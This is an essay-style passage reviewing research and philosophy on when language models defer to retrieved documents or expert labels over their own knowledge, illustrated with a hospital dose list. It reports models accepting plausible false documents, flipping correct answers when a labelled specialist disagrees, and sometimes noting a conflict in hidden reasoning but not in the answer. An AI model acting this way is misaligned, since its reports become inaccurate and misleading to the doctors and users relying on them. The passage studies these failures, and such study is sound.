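This could fail at some hospitals. A neglected list has a lower π than a list with a few typing errors, but its errors might also be mostly outdated limits. A model trained on years of old text may well repeat those, whereas it would rarely share a typing error, so it is a worse check on the neglected list. A children's hospital might ask about drugs the model has learned little about, so that *m* falls too.

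Pham Van and Tran trained a small program on facts from a knowledge graph to estimate how likely each candidate answer was to be right, then applied it to ClashEval, a test in which 89% of the documents contain deliberate changes. With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, the program assigned an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time. Its estimates were most accurate when π was set to the true share of unaltered documents, but they were still poor. A builder who moves a system to a new collection would need fresh examples from that collection as well as a new value of π.

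### Why a large disagreement doesn't identify the culprit

Some methods measure how much the source changes the model's predictions. They calculate the probabilities the model gives to possible next words twice, once with the source in its input and once without it, and compare the results. A common measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the two sets of probabilities, measures how far each set is from that average, and takes the mean of the two distances.

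Suppose the model gives 30 mg a 90% probability without the list and 20 mg a 90% probability with it. The divergence between the two sets of probabilities is large, so there is a conflict. But the divergence would be just as large if the two sets were swapped, and it doesn't depend on whether the true limit is 20 mg or 30 mg.

Proposition 3 extends this to any measure computed from the two sets of probabilities, such as the size of the gap between them. It assumes that, among conflicts, the measure is unrelated to which side is right. The source's accuracy is then the same for small and large gaps, and so is the model's. The best choice, whether following the source, keeping the model's own answer or abstaining, is therefore the same at every gap size. A rule that changes its choice with the size of the gap can't beat the best rule that ignores it.

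It can do much worse. Suppose the source is right 60% of the time and the model 90%, so that when they conflict, the source is right 13.0% of the time and the model 78.3%. If a rule becomes 10 percentage points more likely to follow the source instead of the model as the gap widens, its average score in those conflicts falls by 0.13. If it follows the source in cases where it would otherwise have abstained, the same 10-point shift lowers the score by about 0.07. A method that leans further towards the document whenever it surprises the model is a rule of this kind.

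The argument depends heavily on this assumption, and symmetry alone doesn't guarantee it. If a model holds its correct beliefs more firmly than its mistaken ones, a passage that contradicts a correct belief may produce a different gap from one that corrects a mistake, and the size of the gap would be a clue to whether the passage is right. Pham Van and Tran checked the assumption on GRACE, a benchmark they built for the purpose, and it held there. It would need checking again for other models and subjects.

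The same applies when two doses differ. If a source lists a limit of 20 grams and the model's figure is 30 mg, the listed limit is suspect because hardly any drug of this type comes in doses that large, not because the two figures are far apart. The rarity of such doses is evidence about the source's figure specifically.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Under Bayes' rule, the list is evidence to weigh against other evidence. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski rejects this approach for sources that count as authorities. She extends Raz's account of practical authority to belief, so that an authority's view replaces a person's own reasons for believing something, which philosophers call preemption. The person still has those reasons but doesn't weigh them against the authority's view, much as a driver who stops at a red light doesn't weigh the law against being late. *Epistemic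 Authority*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the book in which Zagzebski set out this view, lists a further condition, that the reason the authority gives a person to believe something doesn't depend on what the authority believes. An assistant that treated the list this way would accept 25 mg from it as readily as 20 mg.

In Zagzebski's view, a person is justified in deferring like this if she judges, after careful reflection, that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the question out herself. The main argument for this view comes from Raz. Suppose the authority is right more often than you are, and you give its view extra weight without always following it. You make mistakes at its rate when you end up agreeing with it but at your own, higher rate when you overrule it, so you would do better to follow it every time.

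The hospital's figures support this. Following the list in all 216 conflicts gives 196 right answers. If the assistant instead overruled the list in a quarter of them, chosen without any clue about which was right, it could expect 151 right answers.

Lackey replies that you don't have to guess when to depart from the authority. She suggests following it except when you know it is wrong, or except when its claim is highly doubtful. Policies like these would work better than following it every time, but they require you to keep considering your other reasons. She adds that even where always following the authority is best, its word may outweigh your own reasons every time without replacing them.

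Raz stated his argument for cases with no other relevant information, so the two positions are closer on this point than they look. If nothing distinguishes one conflict from another, the best policy is the same in all of them, as in Proposition 3. The positions disagree about what to do when something does distinguish the conflicts. There the weighing view is stronger because, as the outdated entry shows, a reasoner who ignores the difference can do much worse.

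Zagzebski makes an exception for outrageous claims. If a doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life, you may conclude that the doctor is not an authority. Lackey asks how a person who has set aside all her own reasons could find the instruction outrageous, since recognizing that depends on what she already knows about pills. Preemption also gives no guidance when two authorities, such as the hospital's list and a national guideline, disagree. If each replaces every other reason, no reason is left for choosing between them.

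*Preemptive Authority* defends preemption against the objection about outrageous claims. It argues that some outrageous expert judgments are true, so outrageousness alone is no reason to reject them, and that the preemption view can reject some of them without rejecting all. The first point also applies to language models. If a regulator discovers a serious side effect and cuts a dose limit to a tenth of the old one, the new figure would look like a typing error to a model trained on older text.

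A stronger argument for full deference is that weighing takes skill. Lackey gives the example of someone who knows he is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. If he weighs her judgment against his own, the bias that makes him unreliable may also affect the weighing. A model is in a similar position if thousands of outdated pages taught it 30 mg, because the same pages also made it confident in 30 mg, so its confidence adds little evidence. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, makes a related argument about policymakers who rely on scientists. A full Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every report an expert might make, including reports on subjects the listener has never heard of. A listener who doesn't know which way experts err can still expect to do better by adopting their figures than by keeping her own, even though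 experts aren't perfectly calibrated (the things they call 30% likely don't happen exactly 30% of the time).

That is a good reason to defer fully, as a working policy, when the source is strong and the model's evidence about it is poor, but not when the model can identify a specific fault.

### Experts who know more and experts who reason better

How far to defer also depends on why the source deserves it. Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, distinguished experts who know more from experts who reason better, as part of an argument about how objective chance should guide belief. Elga draws a similar contrast with a weather forecaster. Normally he defers to her entirely, so if she puts the chance of rain at 60%, he does too. That means trusting both her information and her judgment, and either can fail. She may have excellent data but be too drunk to interpret it, or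 she may be sober but unaware that Elga has been seeding the clouds to make rain.

In the cloud-seeding case, he should believe what the forecaster would believe if someone told her about the clouds, rather than adopt her forecast of 5% or ignore it. Elga calls an adviser a guru if one treats her opinion this way, and an expert if one simply adopts it. If P′ is the adviser's set of probabilities, H is rain and X is the extra information, one adopts P′(H) from an expert and P′(H | X), the probability of rain given X, from a guru.

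A drug committee usually has both advantages over a model, since it has read the trials and knows how to assess them. But it wrote "20 mg" without knowing about the particular patient. If the doctor mentions that the patient is 80 and has failing kidneys, the assistant should look for what the committee would recommend for such a patient, perhaps in a separate entry for older people or for poor kidney function, rather than repeat the general limit or drop the list and rely on the model's memory.

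The same approach applies to newer evidence. If the model learned of a safety warning that appeared after the list's edition date, it has a fact the committee didn't have, but that doesn't suggest it assesses evidence better than the committee does. It should ask the pharmacists whether the warning changes their limit. A model that would only have drawn a different conclusion from the same trials has a much weaker case for departing from the list.

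Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, even to a guru. If his weather forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she had gone mad. Even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because the person choosing an adviser may have chosen badly.

A printed list is less flexible than a forecaster, who can consider new information about the clouds, because the list covers extra information only where its compilers foresaw the case and wrote an entry for it. A rule base does better when its conditions cover the patient, because a program can enter the patient's age and kidney function and get the limit that the experts set for that combination.

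## How readily models follow a source that contradicts them

An assistant that weighed evidence well would follow the hospital's list in most conflicts and depart from it when something about the entry looked wrong. Since at least 2021, researchers have measured what models do in practice, and the early results seemed to contradict each other. Models held on to what they had learned in some experiments but gave it up almost every time in others.

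### Swapped names and invented passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions that a model could answer correctly from a passage and replaced the answer in the passage with another name of the same kind. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When they asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

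The models were versions of T5, an early Google language model, that the researchers had trained further to answer questions from passages. Those trained on Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, kept the original answer up to 20% of the time. Those trained on NewsQA, which asks about news articles, kept it up to 75% of the time.

Much of this tendency to keep the original answer came from the extra training. Among replies that gave either the original name or the new one, Longpre and colleagues found that 27% gave the original when the test question's answer had also appeared in training, compared with 1.5% when it had not. For questions whose answers had appeared in training, the share rose with model size, from under 15% in a model with 60 million weights to at least 50% in one with 11 billion.

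*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) reprints one of these results, in which the model gave the original answer 17% of the time, the new name 47% of the time, and something else the remaining 36%. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) incorrectly treats the 47% as the share of cases in which models ignored the passage, when it is the share in which they followed it.

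Chen and colleagues repeated the test with a system that reads up to 100 passages at once, and replaced the name in every passage that mentioned it. Of the replies that gave either the original name or the replacement, only 3.6% gave the original on Natural Questions, and 8.5% on a set of trivia questions.

The paper's other results suggest that a model's reliance on retrieved passages depends on how useful passages were during its training, rather than on 100 passages simply outweighing its memory. A system trained with 50 passages per question and then tested with just one kept the original answer 0.3% of the time, while one trained and tested with a single passage kept it 10.1% of the time. A single retrieved passage contained the right answer in less than half of cases, so a system trained that way often had to answer from memory. With 100 passages, the answer was there almost 90% of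 the time. Longpre and colleagues had also found that models ignored passages more often if their training had paired questions with less relevant ones.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names in a passage leaves signs of the change. For example, changing "Washington D.C." to "London" in a sentence about the capital of the USA leaves a mention of the Washington Monument. So they asked ChatGPT to write new passages that argued for a different answer. One described Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace.

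They tried both methods on the same models. With swapped names, the commercial models mostly kept their own answers. With two invented passages contradicting their answers and none supporting them, ChatGPT kept its own answer 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 8.9%, counting only replies that chose one of the two answers.

The same models again often kept their own answer when the input also contained a passage supporting it. GPT-4 kept its answer 65.4% of the time with one supporting and one opposing passage, and 50.3% of the time with one supporting and two opposing. A bare claim was also much less effective than a full passage when the input contained a passage for the other answer. ChatGPT chose the contrary answer 56.7% of the time when a full passage argued for it, but 18.8% of the time when the input merely stated it. If a hospital's search tool returns an old leaflet along with the new dose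 list, the model could therefore update its answers much less often than if the tool returned only the list.

A later study, *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), tested the effect of fluent writing directly. It gave 31 open models a false statement, such as that London is the capital of Poland, either as a single sentence or within a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words). Every model followed the passage more often than the sentence, by between 1 and 57 percentage points, with a median of 19.

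That supports Xie and colleagues' explanation, although coherence isn't the only thing that can have this effect. When Fouilhé and colleagues put an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false statement about a capital and the question, Pythia-2.8B, an older model, followed the statement 93% of the time, up from 29%. In some newer models, the paragraph reduced following by up to 39 percentage points.

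### Olanzapine at 3 mg, 45 mg and 300 mg

Most of these experiments used false passages, so a model could score well by ignoring them all. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested both whether models follow false passages and whether they ignore correct ones. They collected web pages about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and had GPT-4o write 1,294 questions from them. Six models answered each question without the page, with the page, and with altered versions of it.

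The alterations ranged from subtle to absurd. In the pages on drugs, sports and news, the researchers multiplied the correct figure by ten factors between 0.1 and 10. They moved years by up to a century. With names, a slight change turned Bob Green into Rob Greene, a significant one produced the fictitious Bilgorn Grevalle, and a comical one produced Blob Lawnface.

The drug pages came from UpToDate, a reference that many clinicians use. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. UpToDate's figure was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it didn't have the page.

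| Figure in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (unaltered) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o corrected itself when the page was right and rejected three of the four altered figures. It accepted 45 mg, which is one and a half times UpToDate's maximum. When it rejected 300 mg, it went back to its own answer of 20 mg, which was also wrong. With every altered page in this example, both the page and the model were wrong, so the best response would have been to decline to answer or check elsewhere. GPT-4o also rejected 12 mg, which is closer to 20 mg than the 45 mg it accepted, so it wasn't simply rejecting the figures furthest from its own.

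Wu and colleagues measured over-deference and under-deference in cases where either the document or the model's own answer was right, but not both.

| Model | Followed the document when only the model was right (over-deference) | Kept its own answer when only the document was right (under-deference) | Followed the document when only the document was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% | 90.1% |
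| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 4.1% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% | 84.1% |

The last two columns don't add up to 100% because models sometimes gave a third answer. The paper also reports lower rates of over-deference for the same errors, 15.7% for Claude Opus in its running text and 30.4% for GPT-4o in another table. These are half the rates above, apparently because they are percentages of all the conflicts, including those in which the document was right.

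All six models made far more errors by following incorrect documents than by rejecting correct ones. GPT-4o and Claude Opus followed correct documents equally often, but Opus was much better at rejecting incorrect ones. How much this improves accuracy depends on how often the source is wrong. If correct and incorrect documents are equally common in these conflicts, Opus is right 74.3% of the time, GPT-4o is right 61.5% of the time, and a program that always copies the document is right half the time.

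The order reverses when the source is reliable. In the earlier example of a hospital list that is right about 98% of drugs, the list alone was right in 196 conflicts and the model alone in 16. At the rates in the table, GPT-4o would give about 182 right answers and Opus about 186, while a program that always copied the list would give 196. Both models would lose more right answers by rejecting correct entries than they would gain by catching wrong ones.

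Wu and colleagues found that the further an altered answer in a document was from the correct one, the less often models accepted it. Acceptance also varied between models. For alterations of the same size, Opus accepted about 30% fewer than GPT-4o.

Models also followed a contradicting document less often when they were more confident in their own answer. The researchers measured confidence as the average probability a model gave to the words of its answer when it had no document, which they could do only for the three models whose probabilities were available. A 10-point rise in this probability went with a fall of between about 1 and 4.5 points in how often the model followed the document.

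Both tendencies are sensible, but neither catches every kind of error. Rejecting implausible figures does little to catch a plausible one that is outdated or mistyped. Relying on confidence helps only if confident answers are usually right. On the drug questions, GPT-4o gave its own answers an average probability of 82% and was right 58% of the time. For Llama-3, the figures were 79% and 32%.

The instructions may also cause some of the over-deference. The standard prompt told models to use the retrieved text to answer the question, which could be read as a request to report what the text says. A looser prompt, which invited the model to use its own judgment as well, made it follow documents less often, especially when its confidence was high.

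Adding four more documents to the input reduced GPT-4o's over-deference from 58% to 38%, with little harm to its use of correct documents. Opus's over-deference fell only from 29% to 24%, and it followed correct documents 78% of the time, down from 90%.

### One sentence against a newer model

In May 2026, Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models on 450 questions, mostly about who directed, wrote or produced something. For each question, he chose a wrong answer of the right type at random and stated it as a fact in the input. For example, he stated that David Nutter directed the film *Supercock* and then asked who directed it. The real director was Gus Trikonis.

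The models answered in two main conditions. In one, they saw only the false sentence and the question. In the other, they first answered the question unaided, then received a second message with the false sentence and the same question.

| Model | Followed the sentence on its own | Followed it after first giving an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% |
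| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% |

These sentences were short and not well argued, so models can follow a source that offers no fluent passage, as long as nothing else in the input contradicts it. This also fits the explanation for the early disagreement, because a bare sentence lacks the details that still point to the old answer in a passage with a swapped name.

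The models' own answers were often wrong too, so the figures in the table are not rates of over-deference. Without help, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek V3 answered 40%. The paper separates right answers from wrong ones in a third condition, where a single message reminded the model of its earlier answer and then contradicted it. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence on 98.2% of the questions it had at first answered correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 93.2% and Llama 4 Maverick on 56.6%.

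Even these rates may overstate how readily the models follow a source that contradicts them. If someone states who directed a film and then immediately asks who directed it, repeating the stated name could be a reasonable response to what they seem to want. The input did not present the sentence as a document that might be mistaken.

Jeripity Venkata attributes the lower rates in the table's last column to the model having committed to an answer. That may be right, but the second message also opened with a warning that a new source disagreed, which the message with the lone sentence lacked. The experiment can't separate the effect of the earlier answer from that of the warning. And since every sentence was false, any drop in how often the model followed them looked like an improvement. If a hospital made its assistant answer from memory before consulting a reliable list, the assistant might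 only become more likely to keep its mistakes.

DeepSeek V3 fell to 53.4% partly because, in a quarter of cases, it gave neither its own answer nor the one in the sentence. The other models did so at most 6% of the time.

### Famous facts and facts that change

Jeripity Venkata divided the questions into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page, a rough measure of how often the fact appeared in a model's training data. When the false sentence appeared alone, popularity made almost no difference except for Llama 4 Maverick. After the models had given their own answers, popularity made a large difference for four of the five.

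| Model | Followed the sentence, least-viewed subjects | Followed the sentence, most-viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 53.8% |

Xie and colleagues had reported something similar for GPT-4, which kept its own answer about 80% of the time on the most popular questions when given passages both for and against it. But Fouilhé and colleagues found the effect in only 17 of their 31 models, and not in Qwen3-32B, the largest. They suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even uncommon facts firmly, although their measure of how common a country's name is may also not match the models' training text.

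Popularity is a useful clue if models know famous facts better, but it says nothing about whether a fact is still true.

*DynamicQA*, a dataset from Augenstein's group, tests this more directly. It separates facts into those that never change, those that change over time, and those that people dispute. Altered passages persuaded models more easily about fixed facts than about changing ones, the opposite of what one would expect. A fact's changeability also predicted the models' resistance better than its popularity did.

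If that holds for medicine and law, a model would be least likely to update where updating matters most, on facts such as doses and statutes. Builders often add curated sources because these facts change. The model would also be too likely to accept a false claim about something that never changes.

Jeripity Venkata looked for the same effect and didn't find it. He used the number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry as a sign of how unsettled the facts were. A subject's popularity helped predict whether a model would follow the false sentence, but the number of edits didn't, and the two were unrelated.

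The two results measure different things, so they don't really contradict each other. A film's director stays the same however often someone edits the film's entry. The count also covered every edit to the entry, including corrections to other facts. The study therefore shows that editing activity is a poor guide for stable facts, but it doesn't test the finding about changeable facts. Jeripity Venkata himself suggests that popularity may matter most for stable facts and changeability for the others.

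### A few words in the question

Instructions had a much larger effect than popularity. In a separate test on 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata either told the models to answer only from the document or told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The document was again a single false sentence.

All five models followed the document essentially every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge instead, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6.1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 7.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11.8%, Llama 4 Maverick 50.6% and DeepSeek V3 70.8%. Gemini had almost always followed the document in the earlier conditions, so this was a default that an instruction could change.

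These results look better than those of Sun and colleagues, whose models struggled to ignore plausible passages. Those passages were longer than one sentence, which may have made them harder to ignore. A warning that works against a single false sentence may not work as well against a page of convincing text.

The wording of a prompt can affect whether a model follows a source, even when the prompt doesn't say which source to use. Fouilhé and colleagues changed only how the question began. When they gave Qwen3-14B a false statement about a country's capital followed by a plain question, it never gave the capital it had learned. When they replaced the question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", it gave the learned capital 95% of the time. They fed the models raw text to continue, without the formatting that chat products use, so wording may have a smaller effect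 in ordinary conversation. But any single percentage for how often a model follows its sources depends partly on the phrasing the researchers chose.

### From single sentences to real documents

Short artificial contradictions let researchers change one thing at a time. If a model accepts 45 mg and rejects 300 mg on otherwise identical pages, the change in the figure must have caused the difference. These tests help show what affects deference. They are much less useful for estimating how often an assistant will make mistakes in a hospital, because a real drug entry may have an edition date, several doses for different patients and a paragraph of exceptions, and most entries are correct.

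Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, reversed the usual design by keeping only questions that a model answered wrongly without help, then giving it a real document containing the right answer. For example, a model that had answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873 received a biography stating that he caught cholera.

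Across six sets of questions, the three open models in the main experiments kept their wrong answers between 0.1% and 6.2% of the time. These rates are far below those in the study with swapped names, and they suggest that models rarely keep a wrong answer when a real document corrects it.

Models that dropped their original answer didn't always give the right one. Llama2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, the two models with full results in the main table, answered correctly about 77% of the time on average. In about 21% of cases, they replaced their original answer with a different wrong one. For these models, misreading the document was roughly ten times as common as ignoring it. Newer models probably read documents more accurately, but a test that checks only whether a model changed its answer would miss these errors.

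Kortukov and colleagues also found that a model was more likely to keep its wrong answer if that answer appeared somewhere in the document. Experiments that replace every mention of the old answer can't detect this effect, but real documents often mention the old answer. For example, a new guideline might lower a limit from 30 mg to 20 mg and include both figures, and a model that had learned 30 mg could pick out the wrong one.

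Every document in this study was right, so the study measured only whether models deferred too little. It can't show whether the same models would have accepted a real document that was wrong.

Augenstein's group compared artificial conflicts with text that a search might return, using *DRUID*, a dataset in which models check claims against evidence from the web. Outright conflicts with a model's knowledge were rare in the real evidence. Artificial datasets exaggerated the importance of these conflicts and how often a passage made a model less likely to accept the passage's own claim. The models relied less on long documents and more on text that resembled the question. No single feature of a document reliably predicted when a model would fail to use it.

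The most realistic test so far of how models respond to wrong documents is *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, November 2026). It selected 86 exam questions in health, psychology and economics that each of its five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help. Another model then wrote documents arguing for a plausible wrong answer, in the style of a social media post, an encyclopedia article or a scientific paper. Following such a document is over-deference, because the models usually answered correctly without it.

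When given an encyclopedia-style document with a multiple-choice question, the models usually chose the document's answer. They did the same on an older dataset built by Xie and colleagues, but they usually did not follow the passages in *FaithEval*, which contradict common knowledge. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often, while Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved more like the two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. So the pattern in the olanzapine example, where the model rejected an absurd dose and accepted a believable one, also appears in current models and with longer documents.

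Only about a third of the replies mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model had learned. Those replies usually gave the model's own, correct answer, although some from Gemini and Qwen followed the document anyway. The psychology documents misled models most often, and replies to them mentioned a conflict least often.

Luo and colleagues then put the documents into everyday requests, such as updating a personal blog or drafting an official leaflet. As the documents became more plausible, the share of replies that flagged a problem fell from nearly all to about a quarter. The models themselves rated the documents' plausibility, so an expert might have ranked them differently. In response to errors, Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse the task, whereas GPT-5.4 usually completed it and corrected the false claim.

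The models flagged conflicts about equally often whether the text was for patients or for someone's private notes, though one would hope for more warnings in text that patients will read. In the multiple-choice test, Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave with the answer. Many chat products hide that reasoning by default, so a doctor using one of these models could receive the wrong figure without seeing that the reasoning had mentioned a conflict.

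## How an expert label changes what models accept

A document's wording and plausibility affect whether a model follows it, and an expert's endorsement may too. If a hospital's list gives a dose of 20 mg and the model's own answer is 30 mg, the model might accept 20 mg more readily when the entry reads "confirmed by the chief pharmacist" than when it cites no one.

The label effect is the difference between how often a model accepts a claim attributed to an expert and how often it accepts the same claim when it is unattributed or attributed to a layperson. A label effect can be appropriate, since pharmacists know more about doses than strangers do. It becomes a fault if the model responds to the word "expert", or to a clinical tone, more strongly than the accuracy of such sources justifies.

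### Nine experts who are right half the time

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models 900 yes-or-no questions, divided equally among reading comprehension, facts that take several steps to work out, and morality. They told the models that the user had already asked one, three, five or nine friends, domain experts or other language models, who had all given the same answer. The researchers chose that answer at random, so it was right about half the time regardless of who had supposedly given it.

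The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine others had unanimously given it.

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning about facts | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Morality | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about as much influence as other language models. These rates include mistakes the tested models would have made anyway. Without any advice, they got 10 to 12% of the reading questions wrong, so friends and other language models caused few extra errors, while experts caused many.

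In a second experiment, Bajaj and Tiganj gave models opposite answers from one human and one language model. When a model changed the answer it had given without advice, the odds that it moved towards the human's answer were 14.45 times as high if the human was called an expert instead of a friend. On the reading questions, 91.2% of changes went towards the human's answer when the human was called an expert, compared with 39.8% when the human was called a friend.

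That figure is easy to misread, because the models changed their answers in only about 4 to 13% of trials. On the reading questions, they switched to the expert's answer in 6.5% of all trials and to the friend's in 1.6%. The expert or friend contradicted the model's original answer in half of the trials, so the models switched about 13% of the time when an expert contradicted them and about 3% when a friend did.

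The expert's influence persisted when the expert was wrong. For Llama 3.3 70B, the only model whose probabilities were available, a wrong expert shifted the odds towards the wrong answer about 20-fold on average, even though the other language model had given the right answer. A wrong friend hardly shifted the odds. When nine experts agreed on a wrong answer, the shift was about 2,900-fold.

A 2,900-fold shift in the odds could be too small. If nine experts were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their agreement would justify multiplying the odds by 4 nine times over, or about 262,000. In this experiment the right factor was 1, because the answers were random, but nobody told the models that. The results therefore show that models respond strongly to the label, but not that they respond too strongly. Bajaj and Tiganj note that they measured sensitivity to how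 a prompt describes a source, and that a model had no chance to learn how reliable the source was.

### When changing an answer pays

Whether deferring does harm depends on which answers a model gives up. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, worked out a simple condition for when it does and tested it on 1,989 yes-or-no decisions. These were 890 biomedical questions, each with a study abstract, 800 statements about contracts, each with an excerpt from the contract, and 299 scientific claims, each with an abstract. The accompanying text was meant to settle the question and stayed the same throughout.

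Each model first answered the question from the excerpt. It then received the excerpt, the question and its own answer again, in three separate versions. The first contained only a request to reconsider. The second added that another assistant had given the opposite answer, and the third also described that assistant as specialised in the field. The assistant gave no reasons, so the difference between the last two versions measures the effect of the expert label.

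Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *h* the share of right answers that the model reverses, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it reverses. Reversing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always makes it right, so

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*

This is positive only when

*b* ÷ *h* > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

At 90% accuracy, the right-hand side is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, so a model must reverse its wrong answers more than nine times as often as its right ones for revising to help.

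Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, and someone then disputes every answer. If the model reverses 10% of its right answers, it loses nine, and it must correct nine of its ten mistakes to get back to 90. If it corrects only three, it ends with 84 right answers, even though it was three times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. If it reverses 20% of its right answers, it loses 18, which is more than it could regain by correcting all ten mistakes.

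The next table gives Tang and Lin's results when the specialised assistant disagreed.

| Model | First answers right | Right answers reversed | Wrong answers reversed | Ratio reached | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
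| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.2% | 12.6% | 22.2% | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 |
| Grok-4.5 | 90.0% | 7.1% | 16.0% | 2.3 | 9.0 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.8% | 4.4% | 13.0% | 2.9 | 8.8 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |

The first five models answered the full set and lost between 1.9 and 16.1 points. All of them reversed wrong answers more readily than right ones, but not by enough to avoid a net loss. The two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, lost the least because they corrected more than 60% of their mistakes. The last four models are newer and answered only 250 questions, with prompts that were constructed differently, so the two groups are only roughly comparable.

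Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model to pass the break-even ratio, but it changed just seven answers, correcting four of its 27 mistakes and making three right answers wrong. It reversed the same shares of right and wrong answers when the prompt merely asked it to reconsider, so the specialist's disagreement seems to have had almost no effect. This behaviour protected it here, but would be under-deference if the source were usually right.

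### How much of the loss comes from the label

Disagreement alone, without an expert label, caused many of the reversals. Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 5.7% of its right answers when asked to reconsider, 22.0% when an anonymous assistant disagreed, and 23.3% when that assistant was labelled a specialist. The figures for GPT-4o-mini were 2.8%, 10.0% and 16.9%, so the label had a much larger effect on it than on Claude Sonnet 4.

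The label lowered accuracy by 5.2 points for GPT-4o-mini and 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B. It made no clear difference to the accuracy of Mistral-7B or Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.0 Flash reversed fewer answers when the assistant was labeled a specialist, and its accuracy was 2.4 points higher. Reversal counts alone don't show these differences in accuracy. The label raised reversals by about 5 points in both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but it clearly lowered accuracy only in Llama.

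Tang and Lin had padded these prompts with filler sentences to make them similar in length, but the padding varied slightly between versions. They removed the padding for a cleaner test and gave the anonymous and specialised assistants the same two-sentence argument. The label then raised reversals by 4.8 points for GPT-4o-mini, 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the four newer models, the increase was between 1.2 and 2.4 points. These increases were too small to be clear for any one model, but they averaged 2.0 points when Tang and Lin combined the results.

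Newer models can still be susceptible to an expert label, despite the smaller effects. When the assistant gave an answer without an argument, the label raised reversals by 6.8 points for GPT-5.6-terra, almost the same as for GPT-4o-mini. It had no clear effect on the other three newer models.

The specialist's argument could do far more harm than the label. In the clean test, GPT-4o-mini first answered 91.8% of questions correctly. After reading the argument from a specialist, it corrected 70.0% of its wrong answers but changed 27.7% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell by 19.7 points. Counting only the corrected mistakes would have hidden this drop.

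### Telling the model that the expert may be wrong

Tang and Lin also varied what the prompt said about the specialist's reliability. In one version they said that such assistants "may be wrong", and in another they said that this one had answered similar questions correctly before.

| Model | Reversals: specialist | Reversals: specialist who may be wrong | Reversals: specialist with a good record |
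|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.8% | 1.4% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.4% | 2.2% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% | 4.4% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 13.6% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
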